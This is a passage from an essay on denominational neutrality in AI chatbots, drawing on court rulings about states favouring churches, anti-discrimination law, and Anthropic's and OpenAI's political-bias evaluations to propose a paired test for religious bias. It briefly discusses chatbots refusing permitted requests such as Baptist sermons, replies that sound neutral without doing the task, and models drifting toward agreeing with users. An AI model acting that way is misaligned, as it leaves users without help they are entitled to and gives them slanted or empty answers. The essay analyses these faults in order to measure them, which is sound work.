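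The rule named no church, and the state defended it as a secular test that happened to affect churches differently. In *Larson v. Valente* (1982), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that defence and held that the rule deliberately separated well-established churches from new ones and from those that preferred to ask the public for money. The bill's history supported that conclusion. Legislators had deleted a phrase because they thought it would cover a Catholic archdiocese, and one senator wondered why they were "so hot to regulate the Moonies anyway" (members of the Unification Church).

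A law that prefers one denomination has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning the state must have a compelling interest and the law must closely fit it. The Court assumed that preventing fraud was important enough, but found that the 50% threshold was a poor way to prevent it. In its example, Church A raises $10 million, including $2 million (20%) from non-members, and Church B raises $50,000, including $30,000 (60%) from non-members. Only B has to file accounts, because more than half of its money came from non-members, even though A received far more from them.

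The Court would not have condemned the rule for its unequal effects alone. In 1971 it had upheld an exemption from military service for people who opposed all war on religious grounds. The exemption helped Quakers, who are traditionally pacifists, more than Catholics, whose church distinguishes just wars from unjust ones. But a Catholic who opposed all war could claim it on the same terms as a Quaker.

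Wisconsin's highest court favoured some denominations while trying to avoid ruling on religious truth. The state exempts church-controlled charities from its unemployment tax if they operate "primarily for religious purposes". Catholic Charities Bureau, an arm of the Diocese of Superior, oversees services such as helping people with disabilities find work. The judges looked for outward signs of religion, such as worship, religious teaching and outreach. They called the Bureau's work secular because it serves people of any faith and does not try to convert them.

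In *Catholic Charities Bureau, Inc. v. Wisconsin Labor and Industry Review Commission* (2025), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Bureau, which had lost a religious exemption because it followed Catholic teaching that forbids using charity to win converts. The justices compared Wisconsin's test to an exemption only for organisations that perform baptisms or worship on Sundays. The test also fitted its purpose badly, because the state exempted similar charitable work when a church did it directly instead of through a separate nonprofit.

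States can still limit such exemptions. Howe (2025), in *Supreme Court sides with Catholic social ministry over tax exemption*, reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson read the similar federal exemption as depending on what an organisation does, not on its motives or how it carries out its work. On that reading, running a food bank is the same activity whether or not the organisation preaches to the people it feeds.

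AI developers can make both states' mistakes. A model that classifies charity work as religious only if it involves prayer or preaching would label a Catholic food bank secular and an evangelical one religious. A rule to warn users about "groups that recruit strangers" doesn't name any church, but it covers Jehovah's Witnesses and Latter-day Saints, who send missionaries door to door, and not churches that grow mainly through their members' children. A developer who is worried that recruits are pressured should check whether door-to-door visits predict pressure. Minnesota's legislators reworded their bill after seeing which churches it would cover, and developers should be suspicious of any warning they have reworded in the same way.

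### Leaving doctrine to the church

The rule against courts deciding doctrine came from a dispute over slavery. In 1865 the national assembly of the Presbyterian Church told its congregations not to admit Southerners who had willingly aided the rebellion, or who believed slavery was a divine institution, unless they repented. The church's regional body in Louisville, Kentucky, called the assembly's recent positions heretical. A Louisville congregation split, and both sides claimed the building. The national assembly recognised the larger group, which had stayed loyal to it.

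Kentucky's highest court had studied the Presbyterians' constitution in a related case and decided that the assembly had exceeded its powers. In *Watson v. Jones* (1872), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to review the assembly's decision in this way. It held that when a church has a hierarchy of tribunals, civil courts must accept the highest one's decisions on faith and discipline. "The law knows no heresy," wrote Justice Samuel Miller. He reasoned that people who join a church consent to its government, and that judges know less about church law than the church's own experts. English courts, by contrast, were willing to decide which side of a divided church had kept the original faith.

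Georgia later used a test like the English one, under which a national church could lose its claim to a congregation's property by abandoning its original beliefs. In 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test too, because it required judges to decide how far a church's doctrine had changed.

Deferring to a church's highest body has a drawback, which became clear in a dispute over a Serbian Orthodox bishop. In 1963 the church's Holy Assembly in Belgrade removed Dionisije Milivojevich, its bishop for the United States and Canada, and divided his diocese into three. Dionisije called the church's leaders pro-communist and sued. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the assembly had broken the church's own rules of procedure and in effect reinstated him.

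In *Serbian Eastern Orthodox Diocese v. Milivojevich* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It held that a civil court may not overturn a church's ruling as "arbitrary" on the ground that the church ignored its own laws. In dissent, Justice William Rehnquist asked whether a court would have to enforce a vote to remove the bishop if the assembly had 100 members and a quorum of 40, but only 30 attended and 16 of them voted for removal. He also thought that enforcing churches' decisions without question, when other private associations get no such deference, could amount to establishing religion.

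Rehnquist's objection matters for models because a chatbot that reports only official decisions takes the side of whoever runs the church. The Court had a reason to accept this result, since control of a monastery and other property depended on who was bishop. A chatbot doesn't have to award property, so it can say both that the Holy Assembly removed Dionisije and that he and his supporters believed it had no right to do so in that way.

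Sometimes the parties don't agree on which authority is highest. In 2019 the patriarch of Constantinople recognised the Orthodox Church of Ukraine as independent, and the patriarch of Moscow rejected the decision. A model can't settle which Ukrainian church is legitimate by deferring to the top of the Orthodox hierarchy, because the two patriarchs disagree about who had the power to decide.

### Settling property by ordinary rules

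Courts can also avoid ruling on doctrine by treating a dispute over a church building like any other property dispute. In 1973 the members of Vineville Presbyterian Church in Macon, Georgia, voted 164 to 94 to leave their denomination. A commission of the denomination declared the 94 the "true congregation". Georgia's courts ignored that finding and looked at the deeds, the congregation's charter, state law and the property clauses of the denomination's rule book. They concluded that the local congregation owned the building and let the majority keep it.

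In *Jones v. Wolf* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court approved this approach by five votes to four. Judges could use familiar property law, and churches could control the outcome in advance by wording their documents carefully. In an earlier Georgia case, for example, the United Methodist Church kept a departing congregation's property because under its rule book local churches held their property in trust for the denomination. The Presbyterian rule book in *Jones* had no such clause.

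But the majority also said that if a court would have to interpret religious terms in a deed or rule book, it must defer to the church on their meaning. The majority sent the case back because Georgia's courts had not explained why the 164 counted as the congregation named in the deeds. Georgia's supreme court then relied on a presumption of majority rule, and the 164 kept the building.

Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that Georgia had decided a religious question after all by applying these ordinary rules. The members had disagreed about doctrine and practice, and the denomination had resolved the dispute in favour of the 94. Georgia had in effect reversed that decision by giving the building to the other side.

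Models can also apply ordinary rules, checking dates, quotations and vote counts in the same way for every church. These checks can establish that the vote was 164 to 94 or that a rule book contains a trust clause, but not which group was the true congregation. Powell's point is a useful warning here, because "Vineville Presbyterian left the denomination in 1973" sounds like a plain fact but assumes that the majority was the church. "Most members voted to leave" avoids that assumption.

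### When a state chooses a religion's representatives

In *Hasan and Chaush v. Bulgaria* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case about a government that picked the leader of a divided religious community. The court hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries. After 1989, some Bulgarian Muslims wanted to replace their Chief Mufti, Gendzhev, whom they accused of collaborating with the communist regime. A new government removed him in 1992, and a national conference elected Fikri Hasan to replace him.

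Gendzhev's supporters held their own conference in 1994 and elected him leader. After another change of government, officials registered Gendzhev's side without giving reasons, and Hasan learned of it from the press. The new leaders then entered Hasan's offices with private guards and evicted the staff. Bulgaria's Supreme Court twice ruled that refusing to register Hasan's side was unlawful, but the government still did not register it.

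The European court found unanimously that Bulgaria had violated freedom of religion. According to a summary in Law and Pluralism's *Hasan e Chaush c. Bulgaria*, a state interferes with that freedom when it favours one leader of a divided community or forces the community to unite under a single leadership. A chatbot asked in 1995 who led Bulgaria's Muslims should have named both men and said which one the government recognised. Blending the two sides' views into one "Muslim position" would have been no better than naming only one man, because it would have implied a unity that did not exist.

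A year later, in *Metropolitan Church of Bessarabia v. Moldova* (2001), the court held that a neutral state could not make one church's recognition depend on a rival's approval. Moldova had recognised an Orthodox church under the patriarch of Moscow but refused to recognise the Metropolitan Church of Bessarabia, which belonged to the patriarchate in Bucharest. The government called the split an internal matter for the Orthodox to resolve. A researcher who leaves Latter-day Saints off a list of Christians because other churches object similarly lets those churches decide who counts as Christian.

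This doesn't conflict with *Watson v. Jones*, where the established body had the final say, because that case decided who would keep a building, and the losing side was free to form its own church. Moldova, by contrast, had denied the Bessarabian church the legal status it needed to operate.

Of these cases, *İzzettin Doğan and Others v. Turkey* (2016) most closely resembles the problem of a default answer. Turkey's Directorate of Religious Affairs employs imams and runs mosques at public expense. Alevis, a large minority with Shia and Sufi roots, mostly worship in assembly houses called *cemevis*, under leaders called *dedes*. More than 200 Alevis asked for comparable public services. The government answered that the directorate served all Muslims and that Alevism was a tradition within Islam, similar to a Sufi order.

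The court ruled for the Alevis by 12 votes to 5 on freedom of religion and 16 to 1 on discrimination. It held that a religious community, not the state, decides which faith it belongs to. Turkey had presented Sunni services as services for everyone. A chatbot makes the same mistake if it tells every Turkish Muslim to ask the imam at their mosque. Alevis disagree about whether their faith is part of Islam, so a model should report the disagreement instead of choosing for them.

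### How far a company resembles a state

All these rulings bind governments. The First Amendment does not restrict private companies, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held that running YouTube did not make Google part of the government, regardless of how many people used the site. States also have powers that companies lack, such as Wisconsin's power to make a charity pay its tax. A person who dislikes one chatbot's answer about Shia prayer can use another.

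Companies may also hold religious views. Longbeard can build a Catholic assistant, but a state that built one for its citizens would be favoring a denomination. A law that required every chatbot to treat denominations evenly might violate its maker's freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show, and that a state can't override those choices in order to get a better balance of views. Courts haven't settled whether the same protection covers what a chatbot writes. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech.

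The cases therefore don't show that a company has a duty to be neutral. They are most useful to a company that has already promised neutrality, because they describe ways of breaking that promise by accident. Wisconsin's judges, for example, believed they were avoiding religious questions, and Turkey said it was serving everyone.

The comparison with government is also much closer when a public body uses the model. If a state school gives its pupils a chatbot that presents Baptist teaching as the teaching of Christianity as a whole, the school may have a First Amendment problem, even though the company that made the chatbot does not.

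Declining to answer has different consequences for courts and chatbots. A judge who won't say who is the rightful bishop still decides who controls the property, and the church's own tribunal has usually settled the question of the bishop already. But a convert who asks a chatbot where Muslims put their hands in prayer gets no help if it declines to answer. A model can refuse to judge doctrine, as courts do, and still describe it. Miller's remark about expertise is another reason to base that description on what a church or school has itself published.

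### Laws that bind companies

Discrimination law applies to private companies, and its rules are strictest in employment. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers with at least 15 workers and defines religion to include "all aspects of religious observance and practice, as well as belief". An ordinary business can't reject a Baptist applicant for not being Catholic, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. An exemption lets religious organisations prefer members of their own faith.

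A recruitment tool that marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned a Shia charity could make an employer liable, and its maker might be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a man who blamed Workday's screening software for his rejections could sue the company as an agent of the employers. His claims concern race, age and disability, but the reasoning would also apply to religious discrimination.

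Two states have since extended their employment discrimination rules to AI. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated decision systems, and that ban covers religious creed. An Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, including religious ones. The federal government, by contrast, directed agencies in an April 2025 executive order to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects, though workers can still bring such cases themselves.

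The law is weaker on services, the category that covers most chatbot answers. Title II of the Civil Rights Act bans religious discrimination in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In 2003 a federal court in Virginia considered whether this ban applies to online services. Saad Noah, a Muslim customer of the internet provider AOL, had sued the company, saying it let other users insult Islam in its chat rooms. The court dismissed the case, partly because a chat room is not a physical place and partly because federal law protects internet companies from liability for what their users write. That protection may not cover text that a company's own model generates.

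California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses of every kind, including online ones, but customers generally have to prove that religious discrimination was intentional. The most direct recent rule on the subject, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also requires intent. In force since January 2026, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against protected classes, which include religion. An unequal effect is not enough to prove intent. The law could therefore apply to a company that set out to disadvantage Shia users, but probably not to one whose model had learned from its training text to treat Sunni Islam as the default.

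British law goes further. The Equality Act 2010 covers services as well as jobs, and under its explanatory notes, denominations such as Catholics and Protestants can count as religions. It also bans indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the provider can't justify it. A Shia user could argue that a chatbot's Sunni default puts Shia users at such a disadvantage. The company might reply that the default suits most users, and a court would then ask whether that aim justified the disadvantage. Since labelling the answer would take only a few words, the company could find the default hard to justify.

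A company whose chatbot refuses to write Baptist sermons might be rejecting the customer or only the message. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a Belfast bakery had not discriminated when it refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage, because it would have refused any customer who wanted that slogan. The chatbot company could make the same argument, but its defence would be weaker because almost everyone who asks for a Baptist sermon is a Baptist.

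European Union law bans religious discrimination in employment but leaves such discrimination in most services to national law. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, to infer their religion. The ban does not cover guessing someone's denomination from what they type.

No court appears to have ruled on a claim that a chatbot's answers favoured one denomination over another. Some complaints may have been settled or gone to private arbitration, which would make them hard to find. A church could also try suing for libel over a false statement about itself, but an early American libel claim over a chatbot's answer failed. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over ChatGPT's false accusation of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned users that its answers could be wrong.

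## Whether tests of political even-handedness carry over to religion

The law leaves most of what a chatbot writes about denominations to the company that makes it. AI companies already test their models for political bias and publish rules on how models should discuss politics. These tests and rules could be a starting point for religion.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for political bias

Anthropic asks a model for the same kind of help from two opposing political sides and compares the replies. One pair of requests concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or telling a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

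- Even-handedness: does the model help both sides equally well? Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
- Opposing perspectives: does a reply acknowledge the other side, for example with a caveat or a counterargument?
- Refusals: does the model decline the request?

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

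The comparison may favor Claude. It ran with its usual system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed about politics, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Sonnet 4.5 also graded its own replies. As a check, GPT-5 graded a sample and agreed with Sonnet on even-handedness 92% of the time, but both models could make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

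OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead varies the wording of the question. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side when several are legitimate, and refusing without a good reason.

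The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Bias appeared mostly in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal wording had a larger effect than charged conservative wording. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 is political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased.

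Both companies tested mainly American politics, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the results are more useful as a guide to method than as a ranking.

### Approximating neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that no model could be fully neutral. A moderate position between left and right is still a position, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from slanted text. Their replies vary too, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a one-sided answer.

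The paper proposes eight approximations at three levels: a single answer, one system's behaviour across many conversations, and all the AI systems people can use. The table applies them to a question from parents about whether to baptise their baby.

| Level | Approximation | What the parents would get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | No answer | Frustrates users |
| Answer | Avoidance | Some history of baptism | May confuse users |
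| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The Catholic, Presbyterian and Baptist views | Long, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | One view, labelled as Catholic | The view may still sway them |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | Ignores their own church |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Their own church's answer | Reinforces what they already believe |
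| System | System transparency | A published account of the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of Catholic, Baptist and other assistants | Some groups can't afford to build one |

Attributing a teaching to a church is a form of output transparency, so the drawback listed in that row matters here. The paper cites research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when the people knew about the bias. A label may therefore correct a reader's belief about which church teaches what, but still leave the reader influenced by whichever case came first or was presented at greater length. Nobody knows whether this is also true of doctrine, where readers may already be firmly loyal to a church.

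The paper concedes that neutrality of justification may be possible, for people who accept that it depends on values such as tolerance.

A model could also aim for its readers' approval. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, the same percentage of people on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it.

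However, requiring equal approval percentages can rule out an answer that more people in both groups approve of. Suppose 70% of Catholics and 70% of Baptists approve of one answer, while 90% of Catholics and 80% of Baptists approve of another. Stray's rule picks the first. Religion makes this problem worse. If 30% of one group rejects any answer that presents a rival's case, that group's approval of such answers can never exceed 70%, and the model would have to make its answer worse for the other group until the percentages matched. Choosing the answer whose lowest approval rate in any group is highest would avoid this, and would pick the second answer.

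### A paired test for denominations

To adapt Anthropic's method, a researcher would first list questions on which two denominations officially disagree. For Catholics and Baptists, these include infant baptism, purgatory and the authority of the pope.

The list of disputes has to be fairly long. Suppose the researcher compares one pair of replies on each of 20 of them and notes which church got the better reply. If the model has no preference, each church should win about ten. One church would have to win at least 15 for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

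The next step is to write matched requests. The pair "explain why infant baptism is right" and "explain why it is wrong" is not enough, because the first asks the model to defend Catholic practice and the second asks it to attack that practice. Neither asks for a defence of what Baptists do, so a model that writes better defences than attacks would look pro-Catholic. Two more requests solve this, as these invented scores show.

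| Request | Church it favours | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why Christians should baptise babies | Catholic | 4.5 |
| Explain why baptising babies is wrong | Baptist | 3.5 |
| Explain why Christians should baptise only people who profess faith | Baptist | 4.5 |
| Explain why refusing to baptise babies is wrong | Catholic | 3.5 |

Across all four rows, each church averages 4.0, so the model shows no preference. The first two rows alone would suggest a one-point preference for Catholics.

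The researcher would then vary the task. Believers are more likely to ask for a sermon, a lesson for children or a reply to an objection than for a persuasive essay. Jokes are a poor test, because a refusal to joke about the Eucharist may show respect for Catholics rather than bias against them.

Scholars from each church could list the main arguments for its position before the test begins, and graders could count how many of them each reply includes. If one reply includes five of six Catholic arguments and another includes only two of six Baptist ones, Baptists got a weaker case, however polite the wording. Graders should also check each argument for accuracy and look for loaded names, such as "Rafidi", an insult for Shia, or "Wahhabi", a label most Salafis reject.

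Researchers should report caveats and refusals separately for each denomination, because an overall rate can hide a difference between them. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of Baptist and Catholic replies, and adds "many Christians disagree" to 60% of the Baptist ones and 20% of the Catholic ones. Its overall rate is 40%, the same as that of a model that adds the caveat to 40% of each.

Members of the denominations should grade some of the replies. Anthropic wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Researchers could test this by mixing the model's case for believers' baptism with cases written by Baptist pastors, then asking other Baptists which ones a Baptist wrote. People can also notice bias in their own favour. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in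 which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers.

Several controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- Sending the same request twice shows how much replies differ by chance.
- Asking for the Catholic and the Baptist case for the resurrection, on which the churches agree, shows whether the model writes better for one church in general.
- Weakening one reply in a pair on purpose shows whether the grader notices. Some of these should sound neutral without doing the task, the fault GPT-5 missed.
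- Reversing the order in which the grader reads the replies shows whether position affects the score.
- Running every model with no system prompt keeps one company's instructions from giving it an advantage.

### What the test would detect and miss

A paired test would detect whether a model drafts Methodist sermons but refuses to draft Baptist ones, gives one side less developed arguments, or attaches more warnings to one side's case. It would also detect small differences repeated across many disputes, which no single user could notice.

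A test that uses paired requests would miss the model's default answer, because each request names a side. A model could defend the Sunni and Shia prayer postures equally well and still tell a convert who hasn't mentioned a school that "Islam says" to fold the hands.

OpenAI's test of political bias includes a neutral question on each topic. A good test of denominations would likewise add a question that names no denomination to each set of paired requests. Two of the five faults it measures also apply to religion. One is covering only one side. The other is stating an opinion as the model's own instead of saying who holds it, which corresponds to presenting one denomination's teaching as the whole religion's.

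Equal scores can also hide faults in how a model treats both denominations, such as misquoting their confessions of faith, so accuracy needs a separate score. Tests of single replies would not show whether a model gradually comes to agree with the user over a long conversation.

### Where religion differs from politics

American politics has two large parties, so one comparison covers most of it, but eight Christian denominations make 28 pairs. Testing 20 disputes per pair with Anthropic's nine kinds of task would take 5,040 comparisons, and some pairs may not have 20 disputes. Many disputes also have more than two sides. Comparing Catholics with Baptists on the Eucharist, for example, leaves out Lutherans, whose view is not a midpoint between the other two. Scoring each reply about a church against a list of that church's arguments is more practical, because eight churches then need eight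 scores per question instead of 28 comparisons.

Evidence is harder to compare in religion than in politics. Anthropic's grader looks for evidence of similar strength on both sides. On healthcare, Democrats and Republicans can cite the same statistics, even if they interpret them differently. But Catholics and Baptists accept different authorities, so a grader that discounts church councils will rate a Catholic case for infant baptism as weak, and one that accepts them has taken the Catholic side on whether councils have authority. The grader should check whether the reply uses the sources that the denomination itself accepts, and uses them correctly. It should penalize invented quotations heavily, because a made-up hadith attributes words to Muhammad that a reader may treat as a command.

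Political tests also make little allowance for material written for members of one group. A higher score for opposing perspectives means a model considers counterarguments more often, which is usually welcome in an essay on tax. A paragraph on why Baptists reject Catholic teaching on Communion would be out of place in a lesson for a Catholic child's first Communion, though a journalist comparing the churches would need it. OpenAI's grader partly allows for this, since it doesn't penalise one-sided coverage that the user requested. A test of denominations should score the child's lesson and the journalist's summary by different rules, and apply each rule to every church.

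Some believers think it is wrong to make the opposing case at all. Until 1966 the Catholic Church kept an Index of books that Catholics could not read without permission. Many Shia jurists forbid keeping or spreading books that mislead people about religion, but make exceptions for scholars who intend to refute them. A believer with this view may object to a chatbot that writes a good argument for the other side, even if the result is fair.

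But religious traditions also have reasons to state an opponent's case well. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval Catholic theologian, began each article of his *Summa Theologiae* with objections to his own conclusion. If a general chatbot followed one tradition's ban on arguing the opposing case, it would have to refuse to help users who hold the opposing view. An assistant built for one tradition can reasonably decline to argue the opposing case if it is clearly labeled. Anthropic similarly lets businesses that build on Claude depart from its political standards.

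Low refusal rates are not always a good sign either. The prompts "Explain why Ahmadis are not Muslims" and "explain why Ahmadis are Muslims" are matched in wording but carry different risks in Pakistan, where a reply to the first can support a campaign against a persecuted minority and publishing a reply to the second can put an Ahmadi at legal risk. Researchers should flag such pairs in advance and check whether the replies attribute the accusation to those who make it and avoid inciting hostility, rather than count every cautious reply as a failure.

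### What the companies' rules say about religion

A test of even-handedness needs a standard, and AI companies' published rules offer little on denominations. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, a paper by CEFE-AI's researchers, reports "almost no mentions of religion" in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec or Claude's 2026 constitution. It recommends that companies adopt explicit policies on religion.

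Anthropic's constitution describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training. The constitution refers to religion only a few times. Its discussion of honesty says that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers does not imply endorsing it, so Claude can give answers that attribute a teaching to the people who hold it. The constitution also asks Claude to be a presence that people of many traditions and religions would have reason to welcome. Neither passage says which branch's teaching Claude should give when a user names only the religion.

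Anthropic could fill much of this gap by extending its standards for political topics to religious doctrine. Under those standards, Claude should use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that under the Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganised in October 2026, a model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. If this rule is applied to religion, a Baptist who asks for the case for believers' baptism should get it, while parents who ask whether to baptise their baby should get the range of views. The rule doesn't settle what counts as an objective answer about doctrine.

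The changes OpenAI announced to its Model Spec concern context, human agency and social norms, and none is specifically about religion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Two of the additions could still affect denominations. One covers how a model should use past conversations and saved memories to understand what the user wants. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to this context without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. Adjusting silently is risky when the context is the user's religion. If a saved memory records that a user is Catholic, the model could give the Catholic rule on baptism without indicating that it had chosen a tradition. It can avoid this by labelling the answer ("in Catholic law"),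 even if it doesn't mention the memory.

The other addition is a default on following relevant social norms, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions. Norms of politeness help when a model talks to a grieving family, but a model that treated the majority's religious practice as a social norm would give a Shia user in Saudi Arabia the Sunni answer.

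OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes guidelines, which context or user history can override, from user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. If the rule on objectivity is a guideline, a user's mention of the clay tablet that many Shia use in prayer could be enough for a model to switch to Ja'fari rulings. If it is a user-level default, the user would have to ask for them.

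Under the 2025 version, OpenAI's personalisation and localisation of its own products should never override any principle above the level of a guideline, except for legal compliance. That exception matters where the law restricts a denomination's teaching, as it does for Shia doctrine in several Malaysian states. OpenAI commits to being open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially when they could affect human rights. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in 2026, so a Malaysian user should be able to find out whether the law has shaped ChatGPT's answers about Shia Islam.

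### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

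The order sets no rule about religion. It mentions the Pope only in a complaint about an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Its definition of DEI also concerns race and sex.

The words "such as" leave room for other dogmas, so an agency could argue that the order bars developers from building one church's doctrine into a model's answers. Even then, the order would not cover most denominational bias, because it only bars developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan or ideological judgments, and a model that treats Sunni practice as Islam's has usually learned to do so from its training text. The order also exempts judgments that the user prompted or can readily see, which would cover a Catholic answer labelled as Catholic. For a federal agency, the First Amendment's ban on preferring one denomination is a stronger safeguard than the order.

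The order may still help explain why companies test politics more thoroughly than religion, because a company that sells to the government has a commercial reason to show that it treats Republicans and Democrats alike, but no comparable reason to publish how it treats Sunnis and Shia. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its political neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The order can't be the whole reason, because Anthropic had reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025, five months before Trump signed it.
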